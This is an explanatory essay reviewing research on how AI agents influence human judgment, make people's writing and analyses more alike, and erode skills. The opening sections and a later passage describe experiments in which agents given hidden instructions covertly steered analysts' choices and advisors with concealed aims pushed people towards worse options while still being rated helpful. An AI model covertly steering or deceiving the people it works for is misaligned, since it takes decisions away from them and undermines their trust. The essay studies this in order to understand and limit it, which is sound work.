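For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip set which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. It could not falsify data, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know the agent had been assigned an option to favour, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German press analysis of the trial, none of them suspected it.

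On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent leaned towards 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The flip rate was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83), which is how much more often people chose an option when the agent leaned towards it than when it leaned against it. Even the low end of that interval is a very large effect.

The result for the final recommendation is less certain. When the agent favoured rolling the service out, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), so a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time even if the agent's lean had no effect.

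But the agent may already have had most of its influence by that stage. Each of the four earlier choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% is rough because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict. Still, an agent could probably have shifted the final recommendation without ever mentioning it.

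KIberblick reports that the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. In the 38 cases where the analyst had already stated a preference, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. One analyst had read the background material for more than 40 minutes and written a detailed plan. When the agent proposed changing two of the plan's main choices, the analyst told it to go ahead.

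Afterwards, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked in a questionnaire why they had chosen one option over the other, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 15% figure doesn't prove that the others were unaware of the agent's influence, because someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as their reason without saying where it came from. But it does mean a manager can't detect this influence by asking analysts to justify their choices, since they will have good justifications either way. Asking how sure they are wouldn't help either. On a scale from 0 to 100, analysts who had followed every lean rated their confidence in the recommendation at 71 on average, and those who had departed from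 at least one averaged 73.

### Was it reasonable to go along?

If two options are equally defensible, a person loses little by taking the one their agent suggests. The analysts had no stake in the cooperative and, as KIberblick notes, were new to farming, so many of them probably had no view to give up. The agent's arguments were also honest, and it is normal to ask for advice because a good argument might change one's mind.

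This defence is fair to the individual analysts, but it doesn't show that they were in effective control. The options were equally defensible as methods, but they answered different questions. Yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost can rank the same service differently, and which one matters depends on what the board wants. The analysts also didn't weigh the best arguments on both sides before choosing. According to Herdağdelen and colleagues, the agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option", and it rarely explained why a competent expert might prefer the other. Which good argument each analyst heard depended on a coin flip, and most would apparently have found the opposite argument good enough if the coin had landed the other way.

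Some features of the trial probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary work. The agent had instructions to promote one side, whereas an agent without them might mention its preference only in passing. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience. An analyst who had worked with the council for years might hold on to earnings more firmly. But an agent that silently builds its preferred option into the code may meet even less resistance than one that argues for it, because the person may not realise there was a choice.

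The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result, and registering late gives weaker protection. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which would hold under most reasonable changes of method, but it is one more reason to treat the 17-point effect with caution.

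IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the AI agent's influence, although 50 people are too few to rule out moderate differences. Experts can be just as suggestible without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students manipulated listing prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

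### Whether the agent made the work better

The argument for accepting this influence is that the agent also seemed to help. The median analyst finished in 65 minutes with the agent, compared with 90 minutes for a group who worked without AI. Reviewers found serious flaws in 3 of the 50 analyses done with the agent and 6 of the 11 done without it.

However, the coin flips determined which way the agent leaned, and nothing indicates that the researchers also randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. 新智元 reports that the 11 people who worked without it chose to do so. If so, they may have differed from the others in skill, habits or patience, and the agent may explain only part of the difference between the groups. With only 11 people, one more or one fewer flawed analysis would also change that group's rate by nine percentage points.

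*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), a smaller study, gives a less favourable picture. In it, 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and finished less of the test as a result. Participants chose how much to delegate, so this comparison has a similar weakness.

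Expertise seems to have helped more in the study by Ma and colleagues than in the trial, perhaps because the two concern different kinds of problem. An expert can recognise an invalid solution by checking it against what they know. Checking won't expose a choice of yield per hectare over yield per unit of cost, because neither is an error. The same would be true for a reviewer checking the job-training brief for mistakes. An agent could therefore reduce flawed analyses and still make the decisions meant for the analyst.

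### When everyone's agent leans the same way

In the trial, coin flips decided how each analyst's agent leaned, so the agents' influence partly cancelled out across the group. People who use the same model outside an experiment will mostly get the same lean. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

Suppose 20 councils evaluate similar training schemes, and each council's analyst, working alone, would be equally likely to measure employment or earnings. The chance that at least 15 would choose the same measure is about 4%. If all 20 agents lean towards employment, and the analysts follow them as often as those in the trial did, the chance that at least 15 would choose employment is about 95%. Readers comparing the reports would see what looked like agreement among 20 independent experts, although most of it came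 from one model. The effect would be smaller if ordinary leans persuade people less than the ones in the trial did.

IT之家 reports that the researchers warn about this kind of false consensus, including in reviews meant to check whether AI is safe. A single analyst who follows the agent on a close call does little harm, but if thousands do, some defensible options may hardly ever get tried, and nobody will learn that they lead to a different conclusion. People's writing can lose variety in a similar way.

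Giving each agent a different outlook may not restore the variety. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, researchers told two coding agents to assume that immigration reduces support for social policy. Human researchers' own beliefs on this question are a major reason their estimates differ. Both agents' average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents in the judgment-call trial did change what they argued for, but their instructions named the exact option to favour. An organisation that wants its teams to explore different analyses should therefore probably name the choices it wants them to vary.

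### When suggestions change what people believe

The analysts had to choose a method for a fictional client, and the trial didn't measure whether they would hold the same view a month later. Experiments on co-writing come closer to testing whether a model changes people's beliefs. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested text favouring one side. People with the assistant argued for the suggested side more often, and their answers in a later survey also moved towards it.

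This was an early model that completed sentences as people typed, but in two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The 2,582 participants wrote about other political and social issues, and most noticed neither the assistant's bias nor its effect on them. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift. The information in the suggestions didn't fully explain the shift, so part of it may come from having accepted or written the words oneself. All these surveys took place soon after the writing, and the shift may fade with time.

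These experiments make it harder to dismiss the trial as a case of busy people going along with a colleague. They also suggest another way a system that learns from edits could record a preference it helped create.

In both the trial and ordinary use, the person has to trust that the agent's arguments are honest. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for financial or emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI advisor. Some advisors had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. They shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 79–87% of people still called these advisors helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one, so the difference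 in ratings was too small to warn people that an advisor was dishonest.

### Agreeing with the advice but not the reasons

The analysts often repeated the agent's arguments, so it matters whether those arguments fitted the analysts' own values. A person can accept a recommendation for reasons they would reject on reflection. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with a recommendation from agreement with the reasons for it in an online study of 121 people.

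Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors gave advice on each. One recommended the choice that fit the participant's values but justified it with a competing value. Another argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite choice. The third gave a recommendation and reasons that both fit the participant's values.

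When choosing which advisor to ask, participants picked the one that agreed with their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time. That was about 10 percentage points more than the one that agreed only with their decision, and 8 points more than the one that agreed with both. The preference weakened when participants were asked which advisor they would use for new tasks. They also rejected all three advisors more often as the advisor's role grew, from 12% of the time for consultation to 38% for acting on their behalf.

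Park and colleagues measured which advisor people preferred, not whether any advisor changed their minds. They also used the questionnaire to infer which decision fit each person's values, so an advisor that "shared" someone's decision may have recommended something that person would not have chosen. Even so, the distinction is useful for judging control. Suppose the agent recommends earnings for the brief because the earnings column has fewer gaps, and the analyst accepts because the council wants people out of low-paid work. They agree this year, but if next year's employment data are more complete, the agent may recommend employment, and an analyst who never noticed its reason won't expect the change.

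The study also gives a small reason for optimism. Many people were willing to consult an advisor that recommended the opposite of what their values favoured, as long as it argued from those values. So they might accept an agent that presents the case against their first choice.

### Limiting the pull of the model's lean

Warnings are easy to add, but the co-writing evidence suggests they don't work. Designers can instead control when the person hears the model's view, or how much of it they hear. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or give the strongest argument for each option, but their trial didn't test either.

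If the analyst writes down "earnings, because the council wants people out of low-paid work" before opening the chat, they at least have their own view to compare with the agent's. This takes a few minutes for the handful of decisions that matter. In the trial, the agent's lean changed the final choice by 53 percentage points among the 38 cases in which the analyst had already taken a side, compared with 72 for all analytical decisions. This modest reduction may not come from having spoken first, since people who state a view early may also hold it more strongly. A written note would still show any change of mind, so the analyst could ask what new information justified it.

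The evidence for deciding before seeing the model's suggestion is stronger when a question has a right answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways to make people think before following an AI, including asking them to decide before they saw its advice. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing them explanations alone. But people tended to give the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction might remove the safeguard. The result may not carry over to judgment calls, where there is no wrong answer to make the person suspicious.

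Giving the best case for each option deals more directly with what happened in the trial, where analysts got the case for only one. Turner suggests putting this in the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent points out each choice and explains why a competent analyst might decide differently. The person then has to read about twice as much, which is a good reason to reserve this for choices that could change the conclusion. The model may also write a better case for the option it would have recommended. No published trial has compared one-sided and two-sided advice on decisions like these.

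Hiding the model's preference altogether would remove the recommendation, but the preference could still influence the analyst through which options the agent lists, which it puts first and which it uses in its sample code. Hiding the preference also withholds good advice. The model probably knows more than the analyst about which variables to adjust for, so its recommendation there may be the most useful thing it can offer. The analyst loses much less by not hearing its preference about what "worked" should mean. A system could also hide the preference only until the analyst has answered, which would keep the advice available but add a step.

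Another approach is to run the analysis both ways, which agents have made much less work. Four decisions with two options each give 2⁴ = 16 possible analyses, and an agent that has written the code for one can usually run the rest quickly. If all 16 support renewing the job-training scheme, the agent's preferences on those four decisions didn't determine the verdict. If 8 support it and 8 don't, depending on whether they use employment or earnings, the analyst can take that choice to the councillors. Someone still has to list the decisions, and an agent that does this alone may leave out the one that matters most.

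## Keeping the person's own voice and range of ideas

A model that gives everyone similar suggestions can narrow people's wording and ideas as well as their choice of method. If 20 council analysts ask the same model how to open a brief on job training, each will probably get a competent paragraph, which helps those who would have written something duller. But the model tends to produce continuations it has learned are likely, so it offers everyone similar improvements and the 20 briefs become more alike.

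Suppose there are ten good ways to open a brief, and analysts working alone choose evenly among them. Two analysts will pick the same opening 10% of the time. If a model suggests one of these openings 60% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, two analysts who each accept the suggestion they get will match about 38% of the time, though neither can see this from their own draft.

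Some convergence is harmless or even useful. For example, councillors comparing several briefs may find a common layout helpful. Convergence matters more when a group needs a range of ideas, or when readers want to know what a particular person thinks.

### Measuring how alike texts are

Researchers usually compare texts on the same topic, two at a time. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, score each text by its average similarity to the others:

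H(d) = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ sim(d, d′)

Here d is one of n texts on a topic, the sum covers the other texts d′, and sim is the similarity of two texts. The group's score is the average of H over all the texts.

In this invented example, three analysts each write a brief with three points about the job-training scheme. The similarity of two briefs is the number of points they share divided by the number of distinct points across both.

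| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | Jobs, earnings, cost | Jobs, cost, earnings |
| Analyst 2 | Jobs, childcare, employers | Jobs, cost, employers |
| Analyst 3 | Earnings, employers, travel | Jobs, cost, travel |
| Similarity of each pair | 1/5 = 0.2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With the model, every brief covers jobs and cost, which may well make each one more useful. But nobody mentions childcare any more.

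Most studies use software to compare the wording or meaning of texts. Some count overlapping sequences of words. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. These studies may compare each text with the average of the rest instead of with each one in turn. Scores from different methods aren't comparable, and new wording can change an embedding even when the idea is the same. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that stories became slightly more varied as an AI revised them, apparently because it paraphrased sentences without changing the plots.

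### Better stories that resemble each other

In the best-known experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI.

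Access to five AI ideas raised ratings of stories' novelty by 8.1% and of their usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) by 9.0%. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test. But the stories also became more similar to the average of the others in their group, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and 0.72 points with five. These shifts are small, but they are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among people working alone. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than stories by writers without it, which suggests that writers stayed close to the idea they saw first.

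*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI did somewhat better on creative tasks than people working alone (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). The first estimate comes from 21 experiments and the second from only six, with 1,017 participants. Two of those six come from Doshi and Hauser, so the meta-analysis is only partly independent confirmation of their result. Without one outlying experiment, the effect on diversity shrinks to −0.66, which is still substantial.

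Not all studies find that AI narrows the range of people's ideas. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found no sign that AI access made students' essays more alike, even though the essays contained detectable AI text. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025) found that creators who used image generators contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't. Creators chose whether to use the tools, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A community can also gain new ideas while its typical works grow more alike, because many of those ideas can come from a few unusual works.

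Style and ideas don't always become more uniform at the same time, either. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models kept the core content but made the writing simpler and more uniform. A team that checks only whether its reports make different arguments could therefore miss a loss of individual voice.

### Following the writer while changing the tone

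A model can also change a person's voice while following their story. Fundal and Bizzoni (2026), in *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, studied 87 stories, each written by one person and one of four models. The two took turns, ten each, adding about 25 to 30 words at a time. The researchers scored how negative or positive each turn was using lists of positive and negative words.

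The models followed the person's tone more closely than people followed the models'. On average, though, the models' turns were more positive than people's, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so someone writing a bleak story with a model might have to keep correcting the tone. Claude's turns were more negative on average than people's, so the choice of model affects whether a story drifts toward a more positive or a more negative tone.

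People's turns were also less predictable than the models', and the next turn took up more of what was new in them. Fundal and Bizzoni suggest that people drove the stories while the models elaborated. But they measured predictability with another language model, and AI text may be easier for such a model to predict whatever its content. They also had no stories by two people for comparison, so some of these patterns may occur in any collaboration. The study looked at influence within each story and didn't test whether the 87 stories resembled one another.

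### Whether coding agents make research more alike

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) looked for convergence in data analysis. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each ran 20 analyses of whether immigration reduces support for social policy, without human help. In the main comparison, the researchers didn't tell the agents what to assume, and they compared the results with those of 20 human teams drawn from an earlier project.

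Alizadeh and colleagues measured how similar each pair of statistical models was, using the same method as for the briefs in the table above but comparing 174 possible analytic decisions instead of points. The median similarity was about 0.45 among the human teams' models and among Claude Code's, and 0.70 among Codex's. They conclude that the agents did not converge on one strategy. That conclusion fits Claude Code better than Codex, whose analyses were clearly more alike than people's.

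Even Claude Code's analyses may be less varied than they seem. It ran about 53 statistical models per attempt, compared with 16 for the average human team, but many were checks on a preferred analysis, and their variety can hide how similar the main analyses were across attempts. Claude Code's main analysis usually included both the share of immigrants in a country and the number of new arrivals, a combination that no human team used in its main models. Both agents also included Eastern European countries less often than the human teams.

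The study therefore gives some reassurance that agents don't all run the same analysis. It can't show whether researchers who work with agents become more alike, because nobody guided or corrected the agents. In the trial with 50 analysts, people usually went along with their agent's tendencies on individual decisions, which suggests that much of an agent's habitual approach would remain even when people supervise it.

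### The model, the prompt or the interface

Padmakumar and He come closest to isolating the effect of the model. They hired 38 writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. Each writer worked sometimes alone, sometimes with GPT-3, and sometimes with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Both models used the same interface, which offered five continuations at a time. With either model, writers accepted a suggestion about 70% of the times they asked for help, and the model wrote about a third of the text in those essays.

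Average similarity between the essays' main points was 0.154 for people working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. InstructGPT's five suggestions were also more alike than GPT-3's, while the points writers contributed themselves were about equally varied with either model. So the convergence came mostly from the model's text, and training on human feedback probably contributed. These models are old, but Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, still found a small increase in similarity with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

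A model's default style may also suit some writers better than others. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied Indian and American writers and found that AI suggestions moved culturally distinct ways of writing towards styles the model represented more strongly. An average similarity score would show that the writers had converged, but not which group had changed more.

In two studies, changing the prompt did not make language models' writing as varied as people's. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each extra human essay added more new ideas than each extra GPT-4 essay, despite changes to the prompts and settings. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) gave three models the backgrounds of 644 real writers and had some of the simulated writers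 work in their native languages. Every group of simulated answers was still less varied than every group of human ones. Making one model's output much more random increased variety, but about one word in seven was then gibberish.

Prompts can push AI agents towards the same conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code and Codex to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex supported it in only five runs, up from three. If an organisation gives all its analysts a standard prompt that favours one conclusion, their reports may agree for that reason alone.

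The model therefore seems to determine how narrow the range of suggestions is, while the interface affects how much they narrow the finished work. Longer suggestions probably narrow it more, since accepting one settles several choices at once. The stage at which the model is used also matters, and designers can change that more easily than they can change the model.

### Designs that preserve more variety

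The best-supported option is for the person to supply the ideas first. Dong and Yakura asked their 644 writers for metaphors about experiences such as a very boring class, each with a short explanation. One group had no AI, another saw five AI-written metaphors with explanations before answering, and a third wrote their own metaphors and then saw AI suggestions for the explanation only.

People who saw AI-generated metaphors before writing their own produced metaphors that were more alike. When people wrote their own first, their metaphors were about as varied as those of people who worked without AI, but their explanations became more alike. Writing first therefore protects ideas better than it protects voice, so a writer who cares about voice should also write the final wording.

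People may not choose an "ideas first" approach for themselves. AI metaphors improved ratings for both native and non-native English speakers, while help with only the explanation had no clear benefit for non-native speakers. But without AI, non-native speakers had produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, so a group loses some variety when its non-native speakers adopt the model's ideas. A team that wants variety may need to make "ideas first" a shared rule.

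Li and colleagues tested which step a person should take in longer work. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. GPT-4 Turbo did every step except the one assigned to people. Diversity here is one minus the average similarity to other stories on the same prompt:

| The person's role | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revising the story | 0.40 |
| Planning it | 0.36 |
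| Writing the draft from an AI plan | 0.28 |
| Reviewing it for an AI to revise | 0.21 |

Stories written entirely by AI scored about 0.19, and those written entirely by people about 0.53. Having people review AI drafts added almost nothing because the AI could ignore their comments. When people wrote the drafts, the AI's later revisions removed much of the variety. Having people plan the stories worked well because the AI mostly kept their ideas, and readers rated the results about as creative as the AI's own stories. Having people revise AI drafts preserved slightly more variety, though readers may have rated those stories somewhat less creative. The study used an older model and only about 24 short stories per role, but its results suggest that an analyst who only comments on an AI draft will do little to make the brief their own.

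Even when the person writes and the model only criticises, the model's feedback can make people's ideas more alike. If a model tells every analyst to discuss costs, many of their briefs will be about costs. In *Assistance, Not Usurpation*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2026) argue for using models as refiners instead of generators, but they report no experiment of their own. Kumar and colleagues tested something close to this with 247 people writing short essays. The assistants gave at most 50 words of feedback and offered suggestions instead of finished text. One assistant improved the essays but raised the average similarity of their ideas from 0.735 to 0.748.

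A third group in that experiment had two assistants with different roles, such as one for counterarguments and one for evidence. Similarity was 0.737, about the same as without AI, and the essays were still better than unassisted ones. This gives some support for deliberately making options differ, but the difference between one assistant and two wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065). The two assistants also ran on different models, so the benefit may not come from their roles. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one.

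Asking for more options is less promising. Writers in Doshi and Hauser's study converged about as much with five ideas as with one, and InstructGPT's five suggestions were often similar. For the brief, a designer could specify how the options should differ, such as one opening about employers, one about people on the course and one about cost.

Having the model work from the person's own texts has the least evidence behind it. The experiments with PROSE showed that earlier texts help a model match someone's preferences, so working from them may well preserve voice. None of the studies above tests whether it also keeps different people's work varied. It could even make convergence harder to notice, because 20 briefs could make the same three points in 20 recognisable styles.

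### Noticing convergence in a team's own work

Individual writers can't easily notice when their work is becoming more alike, because each sees mainly their own text. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers with access to AI rated their own stories no differently from writers without it. To notice the similarity, someone has to read the team's work side by side.

A team could compare five or six reports from before it used the model with the same number from afterwards, all on similar questions. Someone lists each report's main points without knowing which period it comes from, and the team then calculates the average pairwise similarity for each period, as in the table of briefs. The team could also count repeated phrases. In the essays Padmakumar and He studied, the most common five-word phrase appeared seven times when people wrote alone and 14 times when they wrote with InstructGPT.

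A rise in similarity could also come from a new template or a change in the questions the team answers. To check whether the model is the cause, the team can have it draft a report from the original request ten times, with no other human input. If the recent reports share points with these drafts that the older reports lacked, the model is a likely source. Better still, the team can ask a few randomly chosen people to outline their next report before using the model, then compare those outlines with reports by colleagues who used it from the start.

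Small teams shouldn't rely too much on the score. Kumar and colleagues needed 247 writers to detect a rise of 0.013, while six reports give only 15 pairs to compare. The lists of points are more useful because they can show, for example, that nobody has mentioned childcare since the team began using the model.

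## Keeping the person skilled enough to judge the work

Comparing a team's reports side by side helps only if someone on the team can still tell a good analysis from a poor one. That ability depends on practice, which automation takes away. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automate what they can and expect the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. An experienced operator who has only monitored for months may have lost some of that skill, but has to step in when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned their skills by controlling plants manually, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have those skills.

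An analyst checking a language model's work has more time than a plant operator, and can look things up or ask a colleague. But the analyst first has to notice that something is wrong. Control over the job-training briefs could weaken in four steps:

1. The model writes the code and runs the statistics, so the analyst practises both less.
2. The analyst notices fewer errors, such as a comparison group that differs from the people on the course.
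3. The analyst makes fewer corrections.
4. Because the drafts seem to need little correction, the analyst hands over more work and practises even less.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested directly whether people are worse at finding errors in work they made with a model. In the study, 35 students, academic staff and developers each wrote one small program alone and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had made with the model, and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. They also took longer to find each error in the model-assisted code than in their own, though this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). Using the model saved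 them about ten minutes of programming and added about half a minute of looking for errors.

The experiment may overstate how well people catch a model's own mistakes. The planted errors changed code that had already passed the researchers' tests, and participants said they found many of them by remembering the original. An error in the model's first draft wouldn't stand out that way.

There is less evidence for the other steps. Oertel and colleagues' screen recordings show people testing the model's code about as often as their own, so they didn't make up for understanding it less well by testing it more. The testers who approved more dangerous commands as a session went on also corrected less, but probably because they were tired, not because they had lost skill. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*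 (2025). Many described delegating increasingly complex tasks over time, and some worried about losing the skills they need to critique code. But better models would also lead people to delegate more. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, raises the possibility of a cycle in which delegation weakens ability and so leads to more delegation. None of these studies followed the same people through all four steps.

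### Learning something new with a model's help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when a model helps them. They recruited 52 software engineers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half of them could use a chat assistant that would write a correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts.

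Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

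Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| How the person used the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
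| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. The two people who asked questions about the code after the assistant had written it worked in almost the same way as those who delegated everything, so a manager who saw only the finished code might not be able to tell the two groups apart. But the groups were tiny and participants chose how to work, so the stronger engineers may have been the ones who asked better questions.

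An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), is better evidence that the kind of help matters, because it assigned the help at random. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Those whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. AI can even improve unaided performance. In a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, which Fan also describes, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later.

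These studies measure how people learn a new skill, which Fan distinguishes from using one they already have. The engineers started with no knowledge of Trio and took the quiz within minutes of finishing, so the trial can't show that experienced analysts forget how to run a regression. It does suggest that experience offers little protection when the material is new. Of the 52 engineers, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Analysts often meet new datasets and methods, and those who always have a model apply the unfamiliar methods may never learn enough to check the results.

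### Losing a skill one already has

To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test people on something they can already do, give some of them a model for months, and test everyone again without it. A drop in performance straight after using AI doesn't establish that loss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with arithmetic or reading for 10 to 15 minutes afterwards did worse and gave up more often than people who had no AI help. People don't forget arithmetic in 15 minutes, so this looks more like reduced effort than lost skill.

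*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 people who wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or no tools over three sessions. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The language-model group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity at different electrodes is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched from writing with the model to writing alone, or the reverse. Those who gave up the model still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands.

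Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study needed about 159 participants. They also find that it reports one quoting result in opposite directions in two places, and doesn't clearly explain how it corrected for as many as 1,000 statistical tests. The small sample matters most for the fourth session, the only one that tested people after they stopped using the model. Weaker brain connectivity may also reflect a different strategy or lower motivation. People probably remember sentences they wrote themselves better than ones they accepted from the model, which would explain the trouble with quoting. The study gives some reason to think people engage less when a model helps them write, but very little reason to think they become worse judges of writing.

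Medicine provides evidence from real work, although the AI involved is software that highlights possible growths on colonoscopy video, not a language model. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists who had begun to use such software routinely. In colonoscopies done without it, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the software was introduced to 22.4% afterwards (Sánchez, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026). But the study had only 19 endoscopists, and two related measures showed no significant decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also points out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

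A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of this size more often while using the software, but their rate afterwards didn't differ significantly from their starting rate. This is reassuring, but the confidence interval for experienced doctors still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in the earlier study. The software hadn't improved experienced doctors' detection either, so they may never have come to rely on it. Endoscopists also keep searching the image themselves while the software runs,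 whereas an analyst who delegates a whole analysis loses much more practice.

Longer studies of AI use appeared in 2026, many of them about learners. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students to estimate that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores. Students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters may explain part of the result. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, people answered more accurately with AI, but the answers they gave before consulting it didn't improve. Their accuracy on new questions right after using AI declined over the weeks, though the study had no comparison group working without AI.

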